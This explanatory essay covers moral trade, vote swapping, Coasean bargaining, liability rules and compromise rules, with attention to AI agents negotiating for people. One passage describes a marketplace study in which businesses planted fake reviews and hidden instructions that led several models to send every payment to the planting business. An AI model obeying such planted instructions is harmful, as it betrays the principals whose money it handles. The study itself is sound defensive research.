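In other theories, it matters who acts and why. A vegetarian might think it far more important not to eat meat herself than to stop other people eating it. Ord replies that if her reason is the suffering of animals, she must see at least some value in other people causing less of it. A theory might also imply that a gift to the poor has no moral worth when the donor makes it only to complete a trade. But the poor still get the money, and Ord finds it puzzling that any theory would imply this is no improvement. Societies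 already give people non-moral reasons to behave well, such as the threat of prison for murder.

Ord argues that there is room for moral trade even in virtue ethics, which judges people by their character and might seem to leave the least room for it. He draws on Aristotle's view that people become just by doing just things, so Paul might grow more compassionate by eating as compassionate people do. This argument works less well for AI agents, because a model that is not trained further on its deals would presumably keep the character it had.

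Many people hold some values sacred and refuse to exchange them for money. Ord suggests a virtual currency that buys only moral services, so that nobody has to put a cash price on a principle. Barter may help for the same reason, since Paul gives up meat to help the poor rather than to make money. Neither remedy helps people who object to any bargaining over principles.

Views can also be too alike to trade. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, explains this with hybrid goods, which serve two views with the same resources. Some people might care only about bliss and others mainly about wisdom, and a society whose members were both blissful and wise could suit both groups. But if Annie and Bob both care about worship and believe in different gods, no act worships both gods. Either would probably gain more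 from a deal with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment.

A lottery would not help Annie and Bob. Suppose a plot of land is worth 10 to whoever can build a temple on all of it, and half the plot is worth 5. Dividing the plot gives them 5 each, and tossing a coin for all of it gives them 5 each on average. A fixed boundary is then as good as any deal over the land, and it avoids the need to bargain. They could still agree to stop spending on opposing each other's temples.

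Ord also concedes that a trade may make things worse according to the values of people outside it, and that people may start behaving badly so that others will pay them to stop.

### Vote swapping

Legislators often make moral trades. Ord gives the example of an independent senator who supports several government bills in return for one policy the senator cares about greatly. Voters began making similar trades online during the 2000 American presidential election. Some supporters of Ralph Nader, the Green candidate, preferred the Democrat Al Gore to the Republican George W. Bush. In a closely fought state such as Florida, a vote for Nader could help Bush win. So a Nader supporter there would promise to vote for Gore, and a Gore supporter in a safe state such as Massachusetts would promise to vote for Nader. The trade gave Gore a vote where it might matter without reducing Nader's national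 total, and 5% of the national vote would qualify Nader's party for federal funding.

One site, voteswap2000.com, matched 5,041 people, according to the appeals court's opinion in *Porter v. Bowen* (Fisher, 2007). Because ballots are secret, nobody could check how many kept their promises. Four days after the site opened, California's secretary of state threatened its owners with prosecution, and they switched off the matching. Nearly seven years later, the court ruled that the First Amendment protected the sites and the swaps. The Supreme Court has never considered the question. Votebeat's *Vote-swapping returned in 2024 amid protest movement* (2024) quotes election lawyers who think another court could still treat a promised vote as a form of payment.

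Someone who signs up to swap votes may have planned to vote for the major-party candidate anyway, in which case the partner gives up a vote and gains nothing. Coppock (2018), in *A Field Experimental Test of Vote Swapping*, expected this to be usual. He worked with TrumpTraders.org, a site that in 2016 paired third-party supporters in contested states with Hillary Clinton supporters elsewhere. Of 4,500 third-party supporters who signed up, he randomly left 500 unmatched. In a survey after the election, 25% of the unmatched group said they had voted for Clinton, compared with 57% of the group assigned to matching.

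So the swaps seem to have changed many votes, though about a quarter of the participants would have voted for Clinton regardless. But only 218 of the 4,500 people answered the survey, and Coppock had to rely on their own reports of how they voted. Only 54% of the respondents thought people on such sites could be trusted to keep their promises.

Vote swapping returned in 2024, when some voters wanted to defeat Donald Trump but objected to Kamala Harris's position on the war in Gaza. A group called Swap Your Vote offered two protest votes in safe states for each Harris vote in a swing state. Its founder told Votebeat that swing-state voters had requested this rate because voting for Harris was a lot to ask of them. The scheme got going only two weeks before the election, after many potential swappers had already voted. The organisers matched about 15,000 people, but Trump won every swing state.

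### Repledge

Repledge was a plan to let political donors cancel their gifts as Rebecca and Christopher did. Its founder, Eric Zolt, asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC) in 2012 whether the site would be legal. The FEC's *Certification* (2012) records that the commissioners split 3–3 on each of two draft answers. The FEC needed four votes to issue an opinion, so Zolt did not get one, and the site came down before anyone could use it.

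Zolt asked again three years later and won approval. The FEC's *Advisory Opinion 2015-08* (2015) explains how the site would work. If supporters of one candidate pledged $1,000 and supporters of the opponent pledged $700, $1,400 would go to charities the donors had chosen, and the remaining $300 would go to the first candidate. That candidate's campaign would receive 30% of each of its supporters' pledges. A payment company would place a hold on every donor's card, and nobody could withdraw a pledge after that.

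The hold on donors' cards makes promises unnecessary, a large advantage over vote swapping. But a donor who would have given $100 to a charity anyway can still pledge it to a candidate first, and so cancel $100 of the opponent's funds at no extra cost.

Repledge never ran, even though the FEC approved it. Pelc reports that it lacked funds. In 2012, Zolt estimated that it would cost $2 million, mostly for a system to take card payments. Pelc thinks it would now cost a fraction of that.

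### Would people agree to such trades?

Pelc tested the demand for deals like Repledge's in two survey experiments during the 2024 election campaign. In the first, 2,244 Americans imagined that they had $100 for a political cause and that another person had $100 for the opposing one. The two could agree to give all the money instead to a charity that the respondent had picked from a children's hospital, an animal shelter and a conservation group. 86.2% agreed to the deal when the money would otherwise have gone to Democratic and Republican causes, and 73% agreed when it would have gone to the two sides of the abortion debate.

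Pelc then tried to make the deal less attractive. The second survey took place in the last days of the campaign, included only Democrats and Republicans, and offered public parks as the shared cause. About 83% of the 2,139 respondents still agreed. Strong partisans were less willing than moderates (78% versus 88%), but whether the opponent was a moderate or a strong partisan made no clear difference.

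Pelc's model of the trade suggests one reason why strong partisans hold back from it. Let γ be the value a donor places on each dollar of advantage for their party, and α the value of each dollar for the parks. If both donors give to their parties, the gifts cancel and each donor gets 0. If both redirect their $100, each gets 200α, however strong their political views. But a donor who secretly gives to their party while the other keeps the bargain gets 100γ + 100α, which is 100(γ − α) more than they would get by keeping it too. The temptation to cheat therefore grows with the strength of a donor's views, and a committed partisan may well expect the other side to feel it too.

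Distrust was the most common worry in the first survey. Of the 1,122 people who considered the party deal, 305 doubted that Taylor would keep the bargain, 160 thought people should not make deals on the basis of political or moral beliefs, and 44 felt they would be betraying their own beliefs. On abortion, 329 people raised one of the two moral objections, more than the 256 who distrusted Taylor.

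These figures probably overstate how many people would really trade, because the respondents were deciding about imaginary money. The way someone presents a deal also matters. Half the people in the first survey read a short explanation of how members of Congress trade votes before answering. Pelc expected this to make the deal seem more normal, but it made people less willing to trade. The effect was stronger among those who judge acts mainly by rules and duties, and it disappeared among those who judge mainly by results. Pelc suggests that the comparison may have reminded people of values they hold sacred, or that they dislike such bargaining among politicians. An AI agent that compared a swap to political vote trading might lead its principal to reject a deal the principal would otherwise have accepted.

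## Coasean bargaining over the right to act

A swap of favours works only if each side has something the other wants. If the trust's flood bank harms the charity but nothing the charity does bothers the trust, the charity can't offer restraint in return, so its agent will have to offer money. The economist Ronald Coase explained how such bargains work in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960).

Coase discussed an English lawsuit of 1879 between a doctor and a confectioner. The doctor had built a consulting room beside the confectioner's kitchen, and the noise and vibration of the machinery disturbed his work. The court sided with the doctor. Coase pointed out that the harm went both ways, because the machinery hurt the doctor's practice and stopping it would hurt the confectioner's business. He also argued that the ruling need not have settled whether the machinery ran. If running it was worth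 more to the confectioner than quiet was worth to the doctor, the confectioner could have paid the doctor to put up with it.

### Paying to keep the flood bank shut

Suppose the flood bank is the only thing in dispute. Payments need a common unit, so values are now in dollars. Opening the flood bank is worth $2,000 to the trust and costs the charity $5,000.

If the trust holds the entitlement, it may open the bank whether or not the charity agrees. Without a deal, the trust gains 2 and the charity loses 5. The charity would pay anything up to 5 to keep the bank shut, and the trust would accept anything over 2. At a price of 3, the bank stays shut, the trust gets 3 instead of 2, and the charity loses 3 instead of 5.

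If the charity is entitled not to be flooded, the trust has to buy permission. The trust would pay at most 2 and the charity would want at least 5, so they make no deal and the bank again stays shut. The table adds the reverse case, in which opening the bank is worth 5 to the trust and costs the charity only 2.

| | Trust holds the entitlement | Charity holds the entitlement |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefit 2, harm 5** | Charity pays between 2 and 5; bank stays shut | No deal; bank stays shut |
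| **Benefit 5, harm 2** | No deal; bank opens | Trust pays between 2 and 5; bank opens |

In each row, the bank ends up in the same position whoever holds the entitlement, and only the payment changes. Economists call this the Coase theorem. If somebody clearly holds the right and bargaining costs nothing, the parties will reach an arrangement that no further deal could improve. Under some extra assumptions, it will be the same arrangement whoever held the right first.

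With the original figures, a non-interference rule that leaves the bank to the trust makes the two sides 3 worse off in total than they could be. If the trust can sell its right, everyone still knows from the boundary what they may do if there is no deal, but the parties can move the boundary when it is in the wrong place.

### Where the assumptions fail

Coase knew that bargaining usually has transaction costs. Let *T* be the total for both sides. If the trust holds the entitlement, a deal is worth making only when *T* is less than 5 − 2 = 3. If *T* is 4, the bank opens and the charity bears the loss. If the charity holds the entitlement, the bank stays shut and nobody needs to negotiate. So when transaction costs are high, whoever draws the boundaries should try to give each right to the party that values it more.

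The outcome also depends on wealth. If the charity has only 1 to spend, it cannot pay the trust enough to hold back, however much harm the flood would do. It could still refuse permission if it held the right. Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, gives the example of a poor farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory because he or she needs cash now. Both agree to the sale, but the price reflects the farmer's poverty as well as the harm.

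People also tend to demand far more to give up something they hold than they would pay to get it, which economists call the endowment effect. For example, the charity's trustees might pay 1.5 to prevent a smaller flood but want 4 to accept it, while opening the bank is still worth 2 to the trust. Whichever side starts with the right then keeps it, because the other side's best offer is too low, so the bank opens if the trust holds the right and stays shut if the charity does. An AI agent presumably has no such attachment to a field, but its principal may. Krier leaves open whether agents should correct for the effect or represent their principals' quirks faithfully.

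Bargaining gets much harder when many people must consent. Suppose opening the bank would flood ten farms, costing each farmer 1, and would be worth 15 to the trust. The trust could pay every farmer 1.25 and still keep 2.5, so everyone would gain. But if each farmer has a veto, one who expects the other nine to settle for 1 can hold out for nearly 6, because the trust would still gain a little. If two farmers each demand 6 and the other eight each ask for 1, the total is 20, which is more than the trust would gain, so the bank stays closed.

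The difficulty remains if the trust holds the right. Suppose opening the bank is worth 8 to the trust and still costs ten farmers 1 each. Together they could pay the trust 9 to keep it shut, but each would rather the others paid. If three keep their money, the other seven can offer at most 7, so the trust opens the bank.

Even two parties can fail to agree if neither knows how much the right to act is worth to the other, and a promise that nobody can enforce is not worth paying for.

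### Property rules, liability rules and inalienability

In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972), the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished who holds an entitlement from how the law protects it, and described three kinds of protection. Under a property rule, nobody may take the entitlement without the holder's consent, so the holder sets the price. Under a liability rule, anyone may take it by paying a price that an outsider, such as a court, has set. If the entitlement is inalienable, the holder may not sell it.

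Coase's bargains assume a property rule. A liability rule can work without bargaining, as the next table shows. The table gives the charity's result and then the trust's, assuming that the two cannot negotiate and that the set price equals the holder's true loss.

| Holder and protection | Benefit 2, harm 5 | Benefit 5, harm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Charity, property rule** | 0, 0 (shut) | 0, 0 (shut) |
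| **Charity, liability rule** | 0, 0 (shut) | 0, +3 (trust pays 2 and opens) |
| **Trust, property rule** | −5, +2 (open) | −2, +5 (open) |
| **Trust, liability rule** | −2, +2 (charity pays 2 to keep it shut) | −2, +5 (open) |

Under either liability rule, the bank ends up where the two sides' total is highest, whichever set of figures applies. Under a property rule, this happens only if the right party held the entitlement from the start. Liability rules also prevent holdouts, which is why governments may force owners to sell land, as in Calabresi and Melamed's example of a town that wants to make a park out of many small private plots.

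The weakness of a liability rule is that a court or platform has to estimate the harm, and the holder can't refuse if the estimate is too low. If the court or platform put the charity's loss at 1 instead of 5, the trust would open the bank, pay 1 and come out 1 ahead, while the charity would end at −4. But a rough estimate can still lead to the right decision. With a benefit of 2 and a harm of 5, any price above 2 keeps the bank shut.

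Calabresi and Melamed justified inalienability partly by the harm that some sales do to outsiders. They also thought a society may sometimes protect people from their own choices, as when it refuses to enforce a contract to become a slave.

### Which boundaries between agents should be open to trade

A property rule suits the pump and the flood bank because only two parties are involved, they have time to talk, and each knows better than any outsider what the water is worth to it. The parties can also limit the sale to one summer, so that the trust can reconsider selling its right to open the bank if the next summer's figures are different.

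A liability rule is better when an agent has to act before it can ask, or when it does a little harm to many people at once, provided somebody can measure the harm. Shared computing is a good candidate. Suppose the platform in Paliskara and colleagues' experiment had charged agents for the value of the work lost when they killed other users' jobs. An agent with a job worth 5 would still displace a job worth 2, and the other user would get 2 in compensation. An agent with a job worth 1 would leave the job worth 2 alone. A strict non-interference rule would have protected the job worth 2 in both cases, even though replacing it with the job worth 5 would have produced more value.

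The charge works only if the agent or its principal can pay. An agent with a $500 budget that does $1 million of damage can pay for almost none of it, so a liability rule is unsafe for actions whose worst result would exceed what anyone could recover. Those actions should require consent in advance or be prohibited. A boundary should also stay fixed if the people who would lose from moving it are not part of the negotiation. For example, the selling agents in Anthropic's pricing game would readily have given up their freedom to undercut each other, at the buyers' expense.

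### Personal agents as bargainers

Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, thinks AI agents could lower transaction costs enough to make Coasean bargaining practical in daily life. Everyone would have a personal agent that learned their preferences in detail and negotiated with other people's agents. If a child with asthma lived on a street, the family's agent would set a high price for diesel trucks to enter it. A delivery company's agent would compare that price with the cost of another route, then either pay the residents or reroute the truck. If a neighbour in labour had to get to hospital, the residents' agents would drop the price to zero or even pay to clear the way, whereas a ban on traffic would treat her journey the same as the truck's.

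Krier expects a negotiation that now costs $10,000 in legal fees to cost pennies in computing once agents handle it. *T* would then fall almost to zero, and many boundaries that make sense now only because they are too expensive to renegotiate would become starting points for a deal.

Making bargaining easy doesn't stop people holding out, so Krier proposes some safeguards. In the main example, a developer wants to put up an ugly building and needs every homeowner's agreement. The homeowners form a bargaining club. Each one privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software combines the numbers into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Krier argues that homeowners then do best by answering honestly, because asking for too much may prevent the deal and everyone receives the same clearing price.

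That argument is incomplete. Suppose ten homeowners face a developer who would pay up to 15 in total. Nine would each accept 1, and the tenth needs 1.2. If everybody must agree and everybody gets the same price, the price must be at least 1.2. The tenth owner can claim to need 1.5 and receive it, because ten payments of 1.5 are within the developer's limit. This owner still risks losing the deal by asking too much, but so does anyone who haggles over a price.

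The club could remove the temptation to lie by voting on a fixed and final offer, since nobody could raise the price by claiming it was too low. It would then need a rule for owners who vote no. If the vote must be unanimous, one sincere objector can still stop the project. If a majority can accept for everyone, the minority has to sell at a price it rejected. That is a liability rule, although Krier presents the club as a way to bargain without giving up property rights.

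Krier would also charge people who name high prices a fee modelled on a tax associated with the economist Arnold Harberger. An owner who claims a house is worth $10 million in order to block a development would pay tax on $10 million. At 1% a year, that would be $100,000, compared with $5,000 for an owner who names $500,000. The fee makes bluffing expensive, but an owner who really would not leave for less than $10 million would pay just as much as one who is bluffing.

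Another safeguard protects people who lose when a project fails, such as tenants who would have paid lower rents. Their agents would add up these scattered losses, and any coalition that vetoed the project would have to reimburse them. The homeowners could then stop the building only by paying, much as the charity can keep the bank shut under a liability rule that favours the trust. This may be a good policy for housing, but it replaces the homeowners' right to refuse with a right to pay the developer not to build.

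Krier accepts that agents cannot settle who should hold each right in the first place, for instance whether people have a right to make noise or a right to quiet. He proposes starting from existing law and changing it through democratic politics. He would keep some community decisions out of the market and give everyone an equal vote on them. Public vouchers could pay for basic agents for people who cannot afford them. A voucher would give a poor farmer a competent negotiator, but the farmer would still need the money just as badly.

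The scheme does not cover catastrophic risks. Someone who plans to release a pathogen is not a person to bargain with, and no payment could compensate for a discovery that let one person threaten civilisation. Krier leaves the prevention of such acts to the state, which must also enforce the contracts that agents make. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, protection from such acts is inalienable.

### When friction is useful

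A commenter on Krier's essay objected that some transaction costs are useful, because people show how much they want something, or how able they are, by overcoming them. The commenter gave the example of job applications, where AI makes it so easy to send tailored résumés in bulk that an employer learns less from receiving one. The commenter had recently been impressed by an AI interviewer and thought such tools might repair some of the damage.

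In the wetland example, an official could lose a way to tell how serious a harm is. When a full set of objections costs 4, a party that files one is probably facing a harm of at least 4. When an agent can write the same objections for almost nothing, a party with a slight annoyance files as many as a party facing serious harm.

Payment can replace part of this signal. A trust that pays 3 to open its bank has shown that opening it is worth at least 3. But Krier's scheme also depends on people who ask for compensation, and asking doesn't show how much they would lose, since an agent can claim that a child has asthma whether or not it is true.

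Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, agree that agents will lower the costs of searching, communicating and contracting, but expect new frictions such as congestion. For example, algorithmic help with a job application can raise one applicant's chance of being hired, but when everybody uses it, employers have to screen far more applications and find it harder to pick the right person. As in a prisoner's dilemma, the market may work worse even though each applicant acts sensibly.

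Haggling could expand in the same way, so total spending on it may not fall even if each message costs less. People settle partly because their time is scarce. Shahidi and colleagues point out that an agent is limited mainly by computing power, so it can start negotiating earlier, bargain with many parties at once and keep going for longer.

Lower search costs may not make prices converge either. The internet largely did not have this effect, though many economists expected it to. Sellers may respond to better shopping agents by making their prices harder to compare, and agents that match buyers more closely to their preferences may reduce direct competition between sellers.

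Identity is a further problem, because one person can run many agents. Shahidi and colleagues discuss Sybil attacks, in which one party creates many false identities to gain influence. On Krier's street, one household could pose as fifty and collect fifty shares of the truck's fee. Shahidi and colleagues consider digital identity documents, cryptographic proofs and iris scans as ways to show that an agent acts for a real, distinct person. Each method adds back some of the expense that agents were supposed to remove.

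They also expect platforms to restore some friction, for example by charging people to post. Cloudflare, which manages traffic for websites, already lets site owners charge AI crawlers for each page they fetch, so the crawlers' operators pay for the load they put on the site. A small charge on each opening offer could work the same way in negotiations between agents. A fee of 0.05 would barely reduce the gain of an agent that expects to make 3 from a deal, but it would add up for one that sends out thousands of speculative demands.

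Agents may also make better market designs practical. Some matching systems work well in theory but require everyone to rank a huge number of options, which people find too tiring. An agent that could correctly infer its principal's ranking from a conversation would remove that obstacle.

### How AI agents bargain in experiments

Experiments so far have mostly had agents trade goods and services, so they test the skills needed for Coasean bargaining but not payments to refrain from harm. The game in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to Coase's conditions, because ownership is clear and making an offer is free.

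Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. Green chips are worth $0.50 to everyone. Each player has a private value for each of the other colours, between $0.10 and $1.00 a chip. If one player values blue chips at $0.20 and another at $0.90, every blue chip that moves from the first to the second creates a gain of $0.70 for them to share. Each player proposes three trades, and the other two accept or reject each one. In the study, 216 people played 144 games in groups of three and could keep their winnings from one of their two games. The researchers then ran the same games with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a Bayesian program written for the game, which updated its estimates of the other players' values after each response. No game mixed people with agents or one kind of agent with another.

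The researchers compared each group's total gain with the most it could have achieved without making any player worse off. The Bayesian agents reached 74 to 80% of that maximum, depending on the number of colours. People and GPT-4o reached 54 to 69%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro 42 to 45%. So even with three players, clear ownership and free offers, every group missed at least a fifth of the possible gains on average. Private values are one reason, since no way of bargaining can guarantee the best result when each side knows only its own values and may misreport them.

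People and GPT-4o did about equally well but bargained differently. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for. The language models often offered more than they asked for, sometimes five chips for one, and other copies of the same model usually accepted. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they gave and were often refused. A generous agent loses little when it trades with similar agents, because the gains stay within the group, but it could lose a lot to a tougher opponent. If the charity's agent bargained like GPT-4o, it might pay 4.5 for restraint that the trust would have sold for 2.5. Both language models date from 2024, so these results are better evidence that different bargaining styles can produce similar totals than of how current agents bargain.

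*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when an agent has many possible partners. In its simulated market, customers' agents looked for a restaurant or building contractor, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents and paid for an order. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer benefited only if the order included every item and amenity requested, and the benefit was the order's value minus its price.

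When the researchers gave each customer's agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. The agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still when the search returned more results. As the list grew from 3 businesses to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they could see, even though searching took little effort.

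The agents also favored the first offer they received. Across the models, it won between 60 and 100% of the time, while the third hardly ever won. Bansal and colleagues put the usual advantage of being first at 10 to 30 times, enough for businesses to gain more by answering quickly than by improving what they sell. In a Coasean bargain, any price between 2 and 5 keeps the flood bank shut, so an agent that accepts the first tolerable offer lets the other side choose the price within that range.

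The researchers had businesses try to trick the agents by putting false awards, invented reviews or hidden instructions into their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tricks, but GPT-4o and two small open models often sent every payment to a business that had planted instructions. These models are now old. An agent that speaks for a whole street would be a tempting target for the same attack, since one successful message could make it sell every resident's quiet at once.

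Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested bargaining between agents with real people and their belongings. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents haggled for a week on the company's messaging system with no human involvement. Each person had $100 to spend. The agents listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and people then met to exchange the goods. One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Participants rated the deals as fair on average, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

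The researchers also ran parallel markets in which each person had an even chance of getting either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, sellers with Opus got $2.68 more on average, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. A broken folding bike went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices once the researchers controlled for the higher asking prices of people who gave that instruction.

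The people with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage. They rated their deals just as fair, and of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. A principal who can't see the disadvantage has no reason to complain. The Coase theorem does not determine how the parties divide the gain, and in this trial people with the better model got more of it. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and some had asked their agents to be nice. Larger stakes would presumably give people more reason to pay for a stronger agent.

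Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) looked more closely at how well agents know the people they trade for. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Each person also ranked ten books, so the researchers could compare that ranking with the agent's. The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs of books, while guessing would give 50%. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented. As in the earlier trial, the choice of model affected the outcome more than the instructions did.

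A poor guess about a novel does little damage. But if the charity's agent believed a flood would cost 1.5 when it would really cost 5, it would offer the trust at most 1.5. The trust would turn the offer down, and the fields would flood.

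## Compromise policies that serve several aims at once

The bargains described so far settle one matter at a time, such as a flood bank or a truck's route. Parties that disagree about many things can instead choose a compromise policy, a single plan that serves all their aims. Each party can then give way on one issue and gain on another, so nobody has to work out what each concession is worth.

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines two movements racing to build the first AI with general human abilities, which would let the winner impose its values on the whole future. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to greatly reduce that suffering, even if most habitats disappear. Each side rates victory at 100 and defeat at 0. If they are equally strong, fighting has an expected value of 50 for each.

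Suppose they agree instead to remove 60% of the wild animals that suffer, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that the big animals don't depend on. They keep some of every species and add robot or simulated animals that feel no pain. The ecologists might find this about 60% as good as victory, so each side would get roughly 60 for certain.

Dividing the planet in half would also prevent the fight, but each side would get only 50 if it valued half the planet half as much as the whole. The compromise does better because it gives each side what matters most to it, wherever that is.

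### Sure shares and gambles

Compromise can be worthwhile even when both sides want the same resource. Suppose they can either split it equally or fight for all of it with even odds. The better choice depends on how the value of a share grows with its size *s*, where owning everything is worth 1.

| Value of a share *s* | Half for certain | Even chance of everything |
|---|---|---|
| **Square root, √*s*** | 0.71 | 0.5 |
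| **Proportional, *s*** | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Squared, *s*²** | 0.25 | 0.5 |

With square-root value, the first part of the resource matters most. For example, someone who badly needs one house but would only like a second should take the sure half. With squared value, the gamble is twice as good as the sure half. Tomasik gives the example of an agent that thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size, and so would rather gamble on building one enormous brain than settle for one half as big. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

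The two sides may value shares differently. If one has square-root value and the other has proportional value, the first does as well with a guaranteed quarter as with the gamble, because √0.25 is 0.5. The second needs a half, which leaves a quarter for them to share. A party with squared value needs at least 0.71 to match its gamble, but it can still make a deal with a square-root party, which needs only 0.25. That leaves about 0.04 to spare. Two parties with squared value would need 0.71 each, so no division could satisfy both, although they could toss a coin and avoid the losses from fighting.

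In their essay for Forethought, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse are most concerned about views on which value grows in proportion to resources. On such views, dividing a resource is no better than a fair gamble, as with the temple land earlier, but the parties can still gain if they need different things. Tomasik suggests that one group might want planets for their iron and another stars for their energy. But MacAskill and Moorhouse think each view's best use of resources is probably so specific that no joint project would do much better than letting each group use its own share. If so, what a group ends up with depends mainly on what it had before any trade.

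MacAskill and Moorhouse are much more hopeful when one side's wants have a limit. If most people wanted a pleasant society of a familiar kind, they could have the Milky Way, and a minority who wanted as much happiness as possible could have every other galaxy within reach. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. But they warn that great wealth might make proportional values more common, because people who have satisfied their other wants may turn to the ones that have no limit.

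Many AI agents have tasks with a natural limit. An agent booking a table for six, for example, gains nothing from a second table. If an operator tells an agent to increase sales as far as possible, the agent's values are closer to proportional, and it probably has less to gain from compromise.

### Three rules for choosing the plan

Many plans are usually better for both parties than the fallback, so they need a way to pick one. Suppose the charity and the wetland trust jointly inherit 12 idle fields, which neither may use without the other's consent. Each farmed field is worth 1 to the charity, and each flooded field is worth 0.5 to the trust, up to 8 fields. If they can't agree, the fields stay idle and both get 0.

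One rule maximises a weighted sum of the two sides' values. Another, which John Nash proposed in 1950, maximises the product of their gains over the fallback. A third, which Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975, gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain from any plan that leaves the other no worse off than the fallback. Here those maximum gains are 12 for the charity and 4 for the trust. The table shows the plan each rule selects.

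| Rule | Fields farmed | Fields flooded | Charity's gain | Trust's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Largest sum, equal weights** | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| **Nash** | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| **Kalai-Smorodinsky** | 7.2 | 4.8 | 7.2 | 2.4 |

Maximizing the equally weighted sum gives every field to the charity and no gain to the trust, because a farmed field adds 1 to the total and a flooded one adds only 0.5. If the trust measured its values in units a third as large, each flooded field would count as 1.5 and the same rule would flood 8 fields. So the outcome depends on how the parties compare their units, and agents with different principals may have no agreed way to compare them.

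The Nash product is 6 × 3 = 18. Farming one more or one fewer field lowers it to 17.5. Changing the trust's units would multiply every product by the same number, so the same plan would still have the highest product. The Kalai-Smorodinsky plan doesn't depend on units either. It gives each side 60% of its maximum.

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky plans differ only because the trust can't use more than 8 fields. Without that limit, the trust's maximum gain would be 6, and both rules would divide the fields equally. The limit doesn't affect Nash's plan, which floods only 6 fields. In general, removing a plan that the parties would not have chosen doesn't change the outcome under Nash's rule. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives more to a side that has more to gain, which some people find fairer.

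Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, compares these rules for agents that are too far apart to communicate and must each work out what the others will regard as a reasonable compromise. Treutlein prefers Nash's rule for this purpose. The rule also has some support as a prediction of ordinary haggling, because when two parties take turns making offers and each refusal risks ending the talks, their agreement approaches the plan Nash's rule selects as that risk shrinks. With three or more parties, however, some may do better by leaving the common plan and making a smaller deal among themselves.

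Treutlein objects to the common shortcut of rescaling everyone's values so that they vary equally across the possible outcomes and then adding them up. In one of his examples, the rescaled sum favours a plan that leaves one party 1 below its fallback and the other 3 above. The first party would refuse, since it gets nothing in return for its loss.

Even so, weighted sums are hard to avoid altogether. The economist John Harsanyi proved that any compromise that always respects preferences everybody shares amounts to maximising some weighted sum of the parties' values. His proof doesn't determine the weights. Under Nash's rule or the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, the parties choose a plan first and can then work out which weights would have led to it.

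The weights matter most when separate agents carry out the plan. Treutlein proves that if each agent's actions contribute separately to everyone's results, and small adjustments are possible, the agents must all use the same weights for each side's aims to reach an efficient outcome. Suppose the charity's agent can produce 3 more units of food by giving up 1 unit of habitat on its land, while the trust's agent can produce 2 more units of habitat by giving up 2 units of food on its own. If both make the change, there is 1 more unit of each. Such gains remain possible until both agents trade food against habitat at the same rate.

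### Power, equality and need

Tomasik argues that compromises follow power, whether or not we like it, because a party will refuse any plan that gives it less than it expects from a fight. Weighting each side's aims by its chance of winning can still go wrong.

Suppose the ecologists have an 80% chance of victory, so fighting is worth 80 to them and 20 to the welfarists. Tomasik's formula for the best available compromises is that if the welfarists get *x*, the ecologists can get at most 100 − *x*²/100. The table shows the results of different rules along this curve.

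| | Welfarists | Ecologists |
|---|---|---|
| **Fight** | 20 | 80 |
| **Weighted sum, weights 20:80** | 12.5 | 98.4 |
| **Weighted sum, equal weights** | 50 | 75 |
| **Nash** | 33.3 | 88.9 |

Weights that match each side's odds of winning give the welfarists less than they would expect from fighting, while equal weights leave the ecologists worse off than fighting would. Nash's rule leaves both better off than fighting, and gives the same plan as a weighted sum with weights of 40:60. The Kalai-Smorodinsky plan is almost identical in this case. Nash's rule already accounts for power through the fallback, which is what each side expects from fighting, so also giving the stronger party a larger weight would count its strength twice.

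A party's strength may also change. Tomasik expects the movement to reduce wild-animal suffering to grow, so he would not accept a poor settlement now, much as the founders of a promising company may refuse an early offer. A party may also have something to offer besides strength. In another of Tomasik's examples, one agent wants only paperclips and a weaker one wants only staples. If the weaker agent finds a way to fit paperclips inside its staples, it can ask for more than its strength alone would get it, because it can offer extra paperclips in return.

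Equality is attractive when nobody has a claim to more, but it can mean several things. Splitting the 12 fields evenly leads to Nash's plan. Giving each side the same gain means farming 4 fields and flooding 8, so that each side gains 4, but those gains are equal only if a unit of food matters as much as a unit of habitat.

Neither Nash's rule nor equality gives extra weight to need. Suppose two parties are dividing a resource that neither can use unless they agree. The first party's value is the square root of its share, so the first small amount helps it most, while the second party's value is proportional to its share. Nash's rule gives the first party only a third of the resource, because a little is enough to give it much of the value it could get. A hospital that allocated beds this way would give patients less because their need was urgent.

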